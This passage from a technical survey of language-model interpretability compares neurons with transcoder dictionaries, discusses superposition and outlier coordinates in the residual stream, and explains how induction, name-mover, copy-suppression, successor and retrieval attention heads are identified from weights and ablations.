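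The studies also had different goals. Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons behind one chosen behaviour and left the attention heads and all of the circuit's neurons working normally. Ameisen and colleagues had the much harder goal of replacing every MLP layer at once, on any text, with units a person could read. Even their best dictionary for the 18-layer model reproduced the model's top prediction on only half of the test prompts, although these excluded the easiest ones.

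These differences do not account for all of the dictionaries' advantages. Gemma Scope transcoders still had higher replacement scores than neurons in the later study, and their features for phrases have no equivalent among single neurons. Ameisen and colleagues say that graphs made from neurons can produce useful insights, but that they chose dictionaries because the resulting graphs were simpler and easier to interpret.

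That simplicity can hide some of what the model does. In the Copenhagen example, the separate transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark repeatedly strengthening each other, which the cross-layer graph left out. In two other cross-layer transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the features that wrote most to later layers were the least like neurons. They regard this as preliminary evidence that such long-range connections are not in the model itself.

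The case for dictionaries may be weaker for mixture-of-experts models, whose layers have many more neurons. One layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584. A typical transcoder has twice as many features, so it could in principle have one for each pole of every neuron, but the one that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained had copies of only 25.6% of the neurons. In Gemma 4 26B, another mixture-of-experts model, the best neuron's top passage contained the target phrase for 20.1% of bigrams, compared with none in Gemma 3 4B. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against using transcoders on such models. Their advice is based on few experiments, but most of the leading open models are now mixture-of-experts models.

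## What stays hard to read in MLP layers and the residual stream

In Llama-3.1-8B, 458,752 neurons and the attention heads all add their output vectors to a residual stream with only 4,096 dimensions, and later layers receive only the sum. Many of the neurons' vectors have to overlap, so a component that reads one neuron's signal also picks up traces of others.

### Crowding in the residual stream

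The damage from this overlap depends more on how many vectors are present at once than on how many exist. In a space of $d$ dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 1/64 for Llama. Suppose a later neuron reads a signal of strength 1 along one direction, and the stream also contains $k$ random vectors of the same strength. Their overlaps with that direction partly cancel, leaving interference of typically about $\sqrt{k/d}$. For Llama, this is about 0.16 with 100 other vectors, which is tolerable, but with 4,096 it is about 1, as large as the signal.

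Prieto and colleagues say most research has studied this idealized case, in which features are unrelated. But real features often occur together. If the directions for "Dublin" and "Ireland" overlap, for example, the overlap may do no harm, because a text about one is often about the other.

The best measurements of crowding come from Liu, Liu and Gore, who measured token directions. Because the models they examined represent every token, even rare ones, their theory predicts that a model's error is inversely proportional to its width (an exponent of 1). The Decoder reports a measured exponent of 0.91. The crowding would end only if the stream had as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, so GPT-2 XL would have to be 31 times as wide. These measurements concern the output layer, so they don't show how many other features share the stream halfway through the model.

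Linsefors argues that features are in superposition in the residual stream but not among the MLP neurons. The argument assumes that a model couldn't cope with interference in both. Neurons can remove some of the stream's interference. For example, a ReLU neuron with a bias of −0.5 outputs zero for interference of 0.16 but still responds to a signal of 1. This would be much harder if features overlapped among the neurons as well. The argument also relies on there being many neurons, and each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 3.5 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

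*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* gives some support to the claim about interference. It finds that the good results of a toy model, which seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons, came from a noisy residual stream that mixed the model's inputs. The model's advantage grew with the amount of mixing and vanished without it. Because the model had seemed to be a clear example of neurons sharing work through superposition, this finding removes one piece of evidence against Linsefors, though it doesn't show that neurons never share work in this way.

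An experiment by Shabalin and Piotrowski suggests that neurons combine several functions when an MLP has too few of them. The researchers had trained a new MLP, the student, to imitate one from Gemma 3 4B, and they repeated the test with narrower students. The share of original neurons with a close match in the student fell from 72.6% at full width to 28.2% at half, 6.3% at a quarter and 0.9% at an eighth. Yet the unexplained share of the output rose only from 2.3% to 15.2%, so the narrow students must have reproduced much of what the missing neurons did.

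One neuron in the original model fires on opening parentheses in asides. No neuron in the quarter-width student closely resembles it, and the student's own parenthesis neuron contributes negatively along the original neuron's output direction. A neuron for em dashes supplies most of the signal instead, and other punctuation neurons add to it. The student spreads the original neuron's function across several neurons that mainly do other things.

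Shabalin and Piotrowski created the shortage in this experiment by making a small layer imitate a large one. Linsefors could reply that real layers have no such shortage. Whether they do depends on how many features a layer needs to compute, not on how many dimensions the residual stream has, and nobody knows how many features a layer needs.

The residual stream has no neurons to read, so a sparse dictionary is the obvious tool. But Shabalin and Piotrowski cite work by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs trained from different random starting points learned mostly different features, which makes it hard to know which of the learned directions the model uses. The alternative is to split the stream into what each head and neuron has added to it. This needs no second model, but it produces hundreds of thousands of terms.

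### Coordinates that stand out

Tim Dettmers noticed that in large transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream reach values up to 20 times as large as any other. Elhage and colleagues set out to explain this in 2023. Their own model had 1,280 coordinates, and in a typical layer, 20 to 60 of these went above 6 or below −6 somewhere in a batch of about 131,000 tokens. This is surprising because rotating the stream has no meaningful effect on the model, so one would expect its coordinates to look much alike. A feature in a random direction would put only about 1/36 of its size into each coordinate.

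The researchers replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike and found that the outliers remained, which ruled out LayerNorm as the cause. They also ruled out rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small values in separate coordinates. If it did, rotating the trained model would have raised its loss, but the loss barely changed.

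They then trained two models with random rotations built in. In one, all the layers computed in the same coordinates but exchanged information through a rotated stream. The outliers appeared in the layers' shared coordinates and not in the stream. In the other, every read from the stream and every write to it had its own rotation, and the outliers nearly vanished. Both models learned as well as the original.

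The main remaining possible cause was Adam, the algorithm that updates the weights during training. Adam divides each weight's gradient by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so on the first step it turns a gradient of $(3,1)$ into a step proportional to $(1,1)$. Rotating the gradient by 45 degrees gives $(1.41, 2.83)$. Adam also turns this into $(1,1)$, which becomes $(1.41, 0)$ when rotated back. The same model would therefore learn differently in different coordinates, whereas plain gradient descent would take the same step in both.

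Caples and Neuhaus, who later studied the same question, note that Elhage and colleagues settled on Adam by eliminating other explanations. Elhage and colleagues also say they can't rule out some other cause. A more direct test would be to train the same model with an optimizer that has no preferred coordinates and see whether the outliers still appear.

An unusually large coordinate doesn't necessarily mean anything. If it is 60 on every token, it contains no information about the text. The rotated models also predicted text equally well without outliers in their streams. Removing such a coordinate could still do a lot of damage. If one coordinate is 20 and the other 1,279 are all 1, the large one makes up about a quarter of the vector's squared length, so removing it would change how the next normalization step scales everything else. Damage from an ablation is therefore weak evidence that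 an outlier stands for a concept. A dictionary is unlikely to help, since training an SAE on squared error strongly pushes it to reproduce large values whether or not they mean anything.

### How many neurons a model needs

Splitting the stream by source would be more practical if only a few neurons mattered on each token. Tigges and colleagues removed all but the strongest 320 of 4,096 neuron activations (7.8%) in each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and loss rose 2.9%. The 4,096 neurons are those in the experts (separate MLP blocks) that a router selects for each token.

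inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that this leaves out the shared expert, an additional block that processes every token and that Tigges and colleagues left intact. If it has 512 neurons, as in the previous version of the model, then 832 of the 4,608 active neurons remained, or 18%. That matches inneratom-ai's own figure. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, 12% were enough to stay within the same rise in loss. This is the fairer number to compare with models that have no experts, and it is still quite low.

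inneratom-ai then applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models, 17 of them dense, meaning that every token uses the whole MLP. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed on each token still rose steeply:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
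|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Part of the 20-fold rise may come from the test. The test allows loss to increase by 2.9%, which is a smaller absolute amount for larger models because their loss is lower. The limit is 0.087 nats at a loss of 3 nats and 0.058 at a loss of 2. Zeroing neurons is also especially harmful in Gemma 3, and a trained correction like the one Shabalin and Piotrowski used would probably lower the numbers. But neither effect seems large enough to explain a 20-fold rise.

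Gemma 3 27B's residual stream has 5,376 dimensions. If the model's 286,000 neurons wrote to it in random directions and with equal strength, the interference would be about seven times the signal, by the formula above. The model clearly works better than that, so some neurons must write much more strongly than others, or many must write similar things, as the neurons for words after "an" seem to do.

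These results are consistent with the estimate that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, because a neuron can have a clear job and still be one of 286,000 that the model needs. inneratom-ai plans to test that estimate separately. These numbers are also for preserving all of a model's predictions almost exactly, whereas about 200 neurons were enough to choose between two verbs.

Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may be easier to read. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Lee and Wermter, 2026) used sparse probing to compare neurons in experts with those in dense models. The expert neurons were consistently less polysemantic, and the difference grew as the router sent each token to a smaller share of the experts. inneratom-ai found that much of this apparent selectivity may come from the router. In two models, the neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens the router sent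 them, and sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective.

Suppose a neuron's weights make it respond to both French and computer code, but the router sends its expert only code. The neuron is then easy to read in practice because it never processes French. inneratom-ai hasn't yet repeated the test on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being routed.

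Dictionaries use far fewer units. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 27B, a Gemma Scope transcoder has 41 features active on an average token, while inneratom-ai's figure works out at about 4,600 neurons per layer. But the transcoder doesn't have to meet the 2.9% limit. For a layer of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski report a KL divergence of 4.59 for a transcoder with about 47 active features and 1.23 for one with about 154. So dictionaries, much like neurons, need more units to give a more accurate account.

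### Weak activations

Most of a neuron's activations are close to zero, and a few are very large, either positive or negative. Nearly everything researchers have established about single neurons concerns these large activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect, from informal investigation, that weak activations can be just as interpretable or even more so, but they haven't tested this directly, and their sorting test suggests the opposite.

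The weak activations can't all be noise, since zeroing them in Gemma 3 4B badly distorted the MLP's output. But Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a correction that repaired most of the harm to the model's predictions from the strong neurons' output alone. Whatever it restored must have been either constant or predictable from that output. This suggests that much of the weak activity acts as a background that later layers depend on, and that a person could describe it without reading each neuron separately.

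Transcoder features that copy a neuron mostly leave out its weaker activations, so they are little help in interpreting those activations. But transcoders sometimes pick up activations that a cutoff on neurons would discard. When the strongest transcoder feature on a token was a copy of a neuron, that neuron typically ranked 12th among the layer's neurons. For the 32nd-strongest feature, the matching neuron ranked around 250th, so keeping only the 64 strongest neurons would usually discard it. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't show how much such activations affect the prediction.

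### Early layers

Transcoders rarely copy neurons in early layers. In Gemma 3 4B, the copies' share of feature activity rises from near zero in the first layers to over half by the middle of the model. In the early layers of traced circuits, copies make up at most a third of the units, and a smaller share of the most influential ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic, which would explain why transcoders copy them less. They also found that the early-layer numbers depend on how a transcoder starts training, so the numbers are at best indirect evidence that early neurons are more polysemantic.

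Early neurons should probably be harder to read, though, because a model receives words in pieces and has to identify which pieces belong together. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) used sparse probing to look for more than 100 features in language models. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite it as evidence that small combinations of neurons cleanly represent some features, including two-word phrases.

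The case for dictionaries is therefore strongest in early layers, because some transcoders have separate features for such phrases. But Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure to what extent the model itself represents the phrases as separate units.

### Three neurons and the colour red

The same problem can occur in later layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski gave Gemma 3 4B a short prompt asking for the translation of the Russian word "красное", which the model correctly answers with "red". They looked for a neuron in layer 22 that represents red and didn't find one. Three neurons with broader roles were active on the Russian word instead:

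| Neuron | Activation | What else activates it |
|---|---|---|
| 7405 | 8.00 | Various colours and the word "color" |
| 5039 | 5.31 | "red", but also "transparent", "visible", "display" and others |
| 10102 | 1.40 | Words that sound alike, such as "red", "ted" and "teddy" |

Ablations and the connections in the circuit showed that neurons 7405 and 5039 together write something that helps the model predict "red". Neither neuron identifies the colour on its own, since 7405 could also mean blue and 5039 could also mean transparent, but red is the obvious meaning they share.

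A transcoder feature can use this overlap. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 1 on "red" and "transparent", and neuron B has an activation of 1 on every colour. A feature that adds the two, subtracts 1.5 and applies a ReLU gives 0.5 on "red" and 0 on everything else. One of the transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained had two features whose strongest activations were all on the word "red". Their output directions were roughly

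$$F_1 \approx 0.68\,n_{5039}+0.38\,n_{7405}+0.15\,n_{10100}+0.09\,n_{4137},$$

$$F_2 \approx 0.49\,n_{5039}+0.40\,n_{7405}+0.21\,n_{10102}+0.18\,n_{10100},$$

where each $n$ is the output direction of a neuron. Neuron 10100 responds to fragments such as "rid" and "rip", and 4137 to the letter R. The first combination has a cosine of 0.85 with its feature, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone, and the second has 0.78, compared with 0.58. Both features are therefore mostly, but not entirely, combinations of a few neurons.

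The transcoder also separated some of neuron 5039's other meanings. One feature responded mainly to transparency in the sense of openness and fairness, and another to visibility and see-through things. These features are more useful than the neuron itself for understanding why neuron 5039 was active on a particular word.

The Gemma Scope transcoder for the same layer is one dictionary that would not have helped. Its only relevant features were related to the three neurons, and its copy of neuron 5039 mixed red with transparency, as the neuron does. Shabalin and Piotrowski call their evidence for a "red" feature weak, and it comes from a single prompt.

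Alternatively, the model may have no separate representation of red in this layer and may not need one. If one neuron adds 2 to the logits of "red" and "transparent", and another adds 2 to the logit of every colour, "red" gets 4 and the other words get at most 2. The model would then give the right answer by adding up the neurons' contributions. In that case the transcoder's "red" feature would be a useful summary of what the neurons do together, but no later part of the model would have to read it as a unit. Three mixed neurons also don't show that the layer had run out of space, since polysemanticity can have other causes, as *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* argues.

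Shabalin and Piotrowski tested more generally whether transcoder features separate neurons' meanings, using 50 random neurons from the same layer. They grouped the occasions on which each neuron was active, either by which transcoder feature was active or by running k-means, a simple clustering algorithm, on the activations of the layer's other neurons. In a version of their sorting test, a language model chose which of two groups a passage belonged to, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model was right 94% of the time for groups from one of their transcoders, 93% for groups from k-means, and 79% to 87% for groups from two Gemma Scope transcoders. Two kinds of transcoder that they designed specifically to split neurons did no better than k-means.

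One can often tell which of its meanings a neuron has on a given occasion from which other neurons are active, without training a dictionary. The test shows that the groups make sense to a reader, but it doesn't show that the model treats them differently.

A list of neuron descriptions can miss what neurons do in combination. Here, none of the three neurons' individual descriptions would lead a reader to expect "red". Neel Nanda has raised this kind of worry about incomplete explanations. The Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

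### Features that lie on a curve

Some features need more than one direction. Llama-3.1-8B represents numbers as positions on circles, and each circle takes up two dimensions of the residual stream. A single direction in that plane corresponds to only one point on the circle, so it can't represent the whole quantity.

A sparse dictionary can cover a circle with many directions. If it has eight evenly spaced directions and may use only one at a time, a point halfway between two neighbours is 22.5 degrees from each, and the best reconstruction misses 15% of the point's squared length. With 32 directions, it misses at most 1%. Training for accuracy therefore favours splitting the circle into many features that each cover a short arc. If the dictionary may use two features at once, it can reproduce any point exactly with far fewer directions, but then each feature's meaning depends on which other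 one is active. In both cases, the list of features doesn't show that they form a circle, so a researcher has to discover this by comparing them.

Neurons have the same limitation. The addition neurons in Llama each respond to a range of sums, and only their combined output gives a position on the circle. In Gemma 3 4B, most of the clearest transcoder features for position within a line follow single neurons. The features and the neurons divide the curve in much the same way, and neither makes the whole curve any easier to see.

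Curved features might also help explain why two dictionaries trained on the same layer often disagree, since each could cover the same curve with different directions. A circle alone wouldn't be enough to explain it, because with eight evenly spaced directions in each dictionary, every direction is within 22.5 degrees of one in the other. That is a cosine of at least 0.92, which would easily count as a match. On a curved surface with many dimensions, the nearest directions could be much further apart. Shabalin and Piotrowski mention this possibility but haven't investigated it. Goodfire's *Research* page lists a May 2026 paper by Bhalla and colleagues that, judging by its title, is about whether SAEs can capture neural geometry, so researchers evidently still consider the question open.

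### Signals spread over several tokens

Almost all the methods described so far analyze one token at a time, but a model can also spread information over a passage. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.2 higher on average in formal writing, but varies randomly by about 1 from token to token. The difference is far too small to notice on any single token. An attention head that gives equal weight to 100 tokens averages their values, which leaves the 0.2 difference unchanged and reduces the random variation to about 0.1. The difference is now twice the random variation, and later layers could easily use it.

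A researcher who looked only at this neuron's strongest activations would miss its connection with formality. Averaging over passages before looking for a pattern might reveal it, but the researcher would have to know which tokens the model combines. Shabalin and Piotrowski exclude such patterns from their study, though they suspect these can also be quite interpretable.

A transcoder doesn't solve this problem, because it computes its features from the stream at a single position, just as the MLP does. If the signal is too weak to see there, the transcoder's sparsity makes it likely to drop the signal. A dictionary trained on a later layer might have a feature for formal writing, but that feature would show only the result of an attention head's earlier averaging.

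## Attention heads that can be read directly

Some attention heads do something simple, such as repeating a word from earlier in the text, and researchers can often tell this from the weights without training a second model. A head that averages a faint signal over a hundred tokens is hard to recognize. Most of the basic results date from 2021 to 2024 and concern small models, especially GPT-2 Small, which has 144 heads in 12 layers. Since 2025, researchers have looked for the same kinds of head in larger models.

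### Two tables for each head

A head's QK and OV circuits are the products $W_{QK}=W_Q^{\top}W_K$ and $W_{OV}=W_OW_V$. The attention score from position $q$ to position $k$, before scaling, is $x_q^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_k$. The head then writes $W_{OV}\,x_k$ to position $q$, multiplied by the attention weight from $q$ to $k$.

Only the products $W_{OV}$ and $W_{QK}$ are worth reading, because the coordinates inside the head are arbitrary. For any invertible matrix $R$, replacing $W_V$ by $RW_V$ and $W_O$ by $W_OR^{-1}$ changes the value vectors but not $W_{OV}$. Similarly, replacing $W_Q$ by $RW_Q$ and $W_K$ by $(R^{-1})^{\top}W_K$ leaves $W_{QK}$ unchanged.

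The products still act on residual stream vectors, whose coordinates have no built-in meaning either. In its 2021 framework, Anthropic solved this by multiplying them by the embedding $W_E$ and the unembedding $W_U$:

$$W_E^{\top}W_{QK}W_E\qquad\text{and}\qquad W_UW_{OV}W_E .$$

Each result is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The QK table gives the score between any current token and any earlier one. The OV table gives how much attending to a token changes each logit, ignoring the final normalization.

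Suppose a model knows only three tokens and has read "Anna met Ben". At "Ben", the QK table gives scores of 2.1 for "Anna" and 0 for the other two, which the softmax turns into attention weights of about 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The OV table is:

| Logit that changes | Attending to "Anna" | Attending to "met" | Attending to "Ben" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Anna" | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "met" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Ben" | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |

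The head adds 0.8 × 3 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 2.45 to the logit of "Anna", 0.7 to that of "Ben" and 0.1 to that of "met". If the three tokens were equally likely before, "Anna" now has a probability of 79%. The large positive numbers on the diagonal mean that each token mainly raises its own logit, so this is a copying head. If every sign in the table were reversed, the head would attend to the same tokens but suppress them, and the probability of "Anna" would fall to 6%.

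A real table has about 2.5 billion entries, so researchers summarize it. They can check how often a token's diagonal entry is the largest in its column, or look at the table's eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means some combination of tokens raises its own logits. In a model with one attention layer and no MLP, Anthropic found mostly positive eigenvalues in 10 of the 12 heads, which matched what the researchers saw when they inspected the tables. They warn that a table with positive eigenvalues can still make some tokens lower their own logits.

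The tables also predicted some odd mistakes. One head could raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". But the OV table depends only on the attended word, "keep", so the head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Anthropic found many such errors in its one-layer models.

In deeper models, earlier layers have usually changed the residual stream by the time a head reads it. Researchers partly allow for this by passing the embeddings through the first MLP before building the tables. In models like Llama, the QK product also contains a rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens, so each distance has its own QK table. Partly for these reasons, most of the evidence from weights concerns what heads write.

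### Previous-token and induction heads

An induction head continues a sequence that has appeared before. Suppose a text contains "Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and later another "D". The induction head attends from the second "D" to the first "urs" and raises the logit of "urs".

The tokens alone would not lead it there, because "urs" doesn't resemble "D". It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which attends from each position to the one before and copies information about that token forward. The stream at "urs" therefore includes a vector meaning that the preceding token was "D", and the induction head's keys pick this up. Anthropic calls the arrangement K-composition, since one head affects another's keys. It has a token table of its own:

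$$W_E^{\top}\,W_{QK}^{\text{induction}}\,W_{OV}^{\text{previous}}\,W_E .$$

Each entry is the score between a current token and a position that comes right after a given token. A positive diagonal means that the head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token.

In a two-layer model without MLPs, all the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues both in this table and in their OV tables. The researchers had first noticed these heads because they composed strongly with a previous-token head, but this didn't guarantee positive eigenvalues, since strong composition could also have been negative. (A software bug affected the published figure of composition strengths, which Anthropic later corrected.) The heads also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help.

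Ablations support this account most clearly in small models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that disabling induction heads in small attention-only models removes almost all in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text. The evidence is only suggestive for models with MLPs, where attention and MLP layers can produce this ability together. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) tested the first-layer heads that induction heads rely on, using a two-layer model trained to learn labels from its prompt. Cutting the direct route from these heads to the output lowered accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%, so by the end of training they affected the output almost entirely through the second layer.

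Induction heads appear in every newer model these studies examined, but the number depends on the test. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts a head if its induction score on repeated random text is above 0.3, and finds 13 to 15 such heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) requires a head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to be in the top 5% both for attending to the right position and for copying from it. Seven of the 1,024 heads pass, a real but modest excess over the two or three expected by chance if the two scores were unrelated. Because the cutoff is relative, it could miss some heads that do induction well.

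Induction is also spread over more heads in some models than in others. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) finds high induction scores scattered over many heads in the larger Pythia models, and over fewer heads, mostly in the middle and later layers, in Qwen2.5. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports weak evidence that several heads in one layer share the previous-token role, using largely separate directions in the residual stream. If so, each head's table would show only part of what gets copied.

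A high induction score shows that a head can do induction, but not how much of its effect on ordinary text comes from induction. In GPT-2 Small, some high-scoring heads also have another function.

### Name movers

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) traces how GPT-2 Small finishes sentences in which one of two people gives the other something, such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave a drink to". The answer is the name that appears only once. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before, others pass this information to the last position, and three name-mover heads there attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The induction heads in this circuit mainly signal where "John" first appeared and don't supply the next word.

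The evidence that name movers copy names is strong. On average, 59% of their attention goes to the correct name, and the more they attend to a name, the more they raise its logit. To test the OV circuit separately, the researchers took the residual stream at a name just after the first MLP and multiplied it by a head's OV matrix and the unembedding. For each name mover, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

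Reading the weights reveals much less about why these name movers choose "Mary" over "John". The choice depends on their queries, which contain information from four earlier heads about the repeated name and its position. Replacing this information made the name movers attend more to "John". A table of token pairs cannot show this preference, because either name could be the repeated one.

When the researchers replaced only what the name movers send directly to the logits, using activations from sentences with other names, the model's preference for "Mary" fell greatly. But when they knocked out all three heads completely, the preference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. The circuit has 26 heads and achieves 87% of the full model's preference when the other heads are mean-ablated. That figure covers only this task, so it doesn't show how much of the name movers' activity on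 other text consists of moving names.

### A head that suppresses copying

Wang and colleagues also found two heads that attended to names and lowered their logits. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of them, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, on ordinary web text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

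Its OV table has the negative diagonal from the example above. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, a token is among the ten that the head suppresses most when attending to it. The head responds to what the model is about to predict rather than to the current token, so McDougall and colleagues used unembedding vectors as queries for the QK table. For 95.7% of tokens, the highest-scoring position contained the predicted token itself. Ordinary embeddings gave a much weaker match, so the head isn't just finding repeated words.

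The researchers then removed everything the head does except copy suppression. They kept what it wrote only where it attended to one of the tokens that the model was already predicting most strongly (the top 5%), and only the part that lowered that token's own score. With $D$ for the average KL divergence from the original predictions,

$$\text{share explained}=1-\frac{D_{\text{only copy suppression left}}}{D_{\text{head's direct effect mean-ablated}}}.$$

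For example, if ablating the head gave a divergence of 0.010 and keeping only its copy suppression gave 0.002, copy suppression would explain 80% of the head's effect. The actual figure was 76.9% overall, and 88.1% on the 1% of text where the head matters most.

This test is unusually complete for a single component because it covers a broad range of text and both halves of the head. However, it uses attention weights from the running model, so it doesn't test whether someone could predict how strongly the head will attend. McDougall and colleagues say they have not explained precisely when the head suppresses or by how much. Their analysis was easier because most of the head's effect on the loss goes directly to the logits rather than through later layers.

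### Successor heads

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, looked for heads whose OV tables map "Monday" to "Tuesday" or "first" to "second", with the large entries next to the diagonal. For each token in eight ordered lists, including numbers, months and letters, they checked whether the head raised the next item more than any other item in the list. They called it a successor head if it passed for more than half of the tokens. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

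Gould and colleagues examined the head's input in Pythia-1.4B, which helped explain how one head can handle both months and numbers. The output of the first MLP contains information about an item's place in its list, including the last digit of that place. They first found these digit features with a sparse autoencoder, then recovered similar directions with a simple classifier trained on numbers. The classifier also gave the right digit for 94 of 102 items from the other lists. Individual neurons showed the same pattern. Among the 16 that mattered most for finding the next number, the most common behaviour was to fire at every tenth number, much like the period-10 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues later found in Llama.

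The weights predict the head's behaviour on these lists well, but they are a poor guide to the full range of what it does on ordinary text. The researchers mean-ablated the head's direct effect on random passages and examined the cases where this made predictions worse. Succession, the only behaviour that the table's successor entries describe, accounted for 38.2% of the head's usual reduction in loss. Much of the rest came from other recognizable behaviours, such as completing acronyms, and 28.7% fitted none of the researchers' categories.

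### Labelling heads from their parameters

Researchers found these heads one kind at a time. MAPS, a method from *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024), instead checks every head in a model for many operations. For each operation, it uses a list of token pairs, such as countries and their capitals. A head's score is the share of pairs in which the second token is among the 10 tokens that the first promotes most in the head's OV table (25 in Llama, which has a larger vocabulary).

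Elhelo and Geva tested 20 relations in six models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama-3.1 70B. They counted a head as implementing a relation if it scored at least 15%, so a head that promoted the right capital for 15 countries out of 100 would qualify. This is a low bar for calling something a head's function, but it is far above chance, because 10 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 would almost never include the right one.

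They then compared the scores with what the heads wrote when the model read prompts such as "This is a document about England". For most relations in Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.95 when they made the head attend only to the word itself. The correlation usually stayed high under normal attention, but for finding a word's last letter it fell from 0.67 to 0.36. The OV table can show what a head would write about a word, but not whether the head will attend to it.

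Ablations gave the best evidence that the labels matter. In Pythia 12B, the researchers removed the highest-scoring heads for a relation, up to 150 of them, and measured accuracy on questions that need it:

| Relation | Whole model | Relation's heads removed | Same number of random heads removed | Other tasks, before and after removing the relation's heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% | 89% → 90% |
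| Copying a name | 100% | 24% | 100% | 90% → 92% |
| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 20% | 82% | 92% → 63% |
| Word to first letter | 91% | 34% | 87% | 91% → 74% |
| Copying any word | 100% | 68% | 100% | 95% → 88% |

Removing the capital heads mostly affects capitals, while removing the comparative heads also does a lot of damage to other tasks. In the Llama-3.1 models, the effects were often smaller, but for nine of 11 relations they were still larger than in the random and control tests. Because these ablations remove many heads at once, a mislabeled head could go unnoticed.

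MAPS can also label heads without a list of relations. For each of 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, Elhelo and Geva took the 30 tokens on which the OV matrix acts most strongly and the five tokens that each of them promotes most. They then asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern. It found one in 62% of heads. The share was between 60% and 96% in the middle and upper layers, and between 20% and 60% in the early and last ones. One head turns "day" into "month", "month" into "year" and "year" into "decade". In a study with human judges, GPT-4o correctly judged whether there was a pattern 80% of the time.

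The 62% is only the share of heads whose strongest entries look meaningful, and the judges checked lists of tokens, not the heads' effects on text. MAPS also leaves out the QK circuit, and it can't represent operations that involve positions or whole phrases. But it recovered the name movers and capital heads that earlier researchers had identified in two smaller GPT-2 models. It also found 25 more heads in GPT-2 Small with similar operations, so the earlier task-by-task work had evidently missed many.

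For heads that mainly affect a neuron, another method works backwards from that neuron. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) describes how researchers pick a neuron that predicts a particular token, find prompts that activate it strongly, identify the heads responsible, and generate explanations of those heads. This links each head to a neuron it affects, but only for the neurons chosen at the start.

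### Retrieval heads

Retrieval heads are the kind that has had the most practical use in current models. They copy a needed piece of text from far back in a long document. Wu and colleagues (2025) found them by hiding a short answer, the "needle", in thousands of irrelevant words and asking the model for it. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) sets out the method. A head gets credit for a token of the needle if, while the model writes that token, the head's highest attention weight is on the same token in the document. With $g_h$ for the tokens that head $h$ retrieves and $k$ for those in the needle, its score in one test is

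$$\frac{|g_h\cap k|}{|k|},$$

and researchers average this over many tests. If a needle has ten tokens and the head's attention is on the right one for six of them, the score is 0.6.

Typically, fewer than 5% of a model's heads score high enough to count as retrieval heads, according to *DySCO* (2026). *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) describes how masking these heads sharply reduces factual accuracy on long texts, while masking other heads does not. It also distinguishes them from induction heads, which match a repeated token and predict what followed it earlier. A retrieval head finds the passage that answers a question, even if the two share no words.

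The evidence for retrieval heads comes from behaviour and ablation, and hardly at all from weights. The score used to identify them counts only exact copying, so it can miss heads that find a relevant passage for the model to paraphrase. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points this out and adds that heads chosen by copying don't carry over well from one subject area to another. It instead selects heads by how much they attend from the question to the relevant passage, and DySCO adopts this method because the resulting heads generalize better. Different papers therefore use "retrieval" for slightly different sets of heads.

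### Replacing attention with short programs

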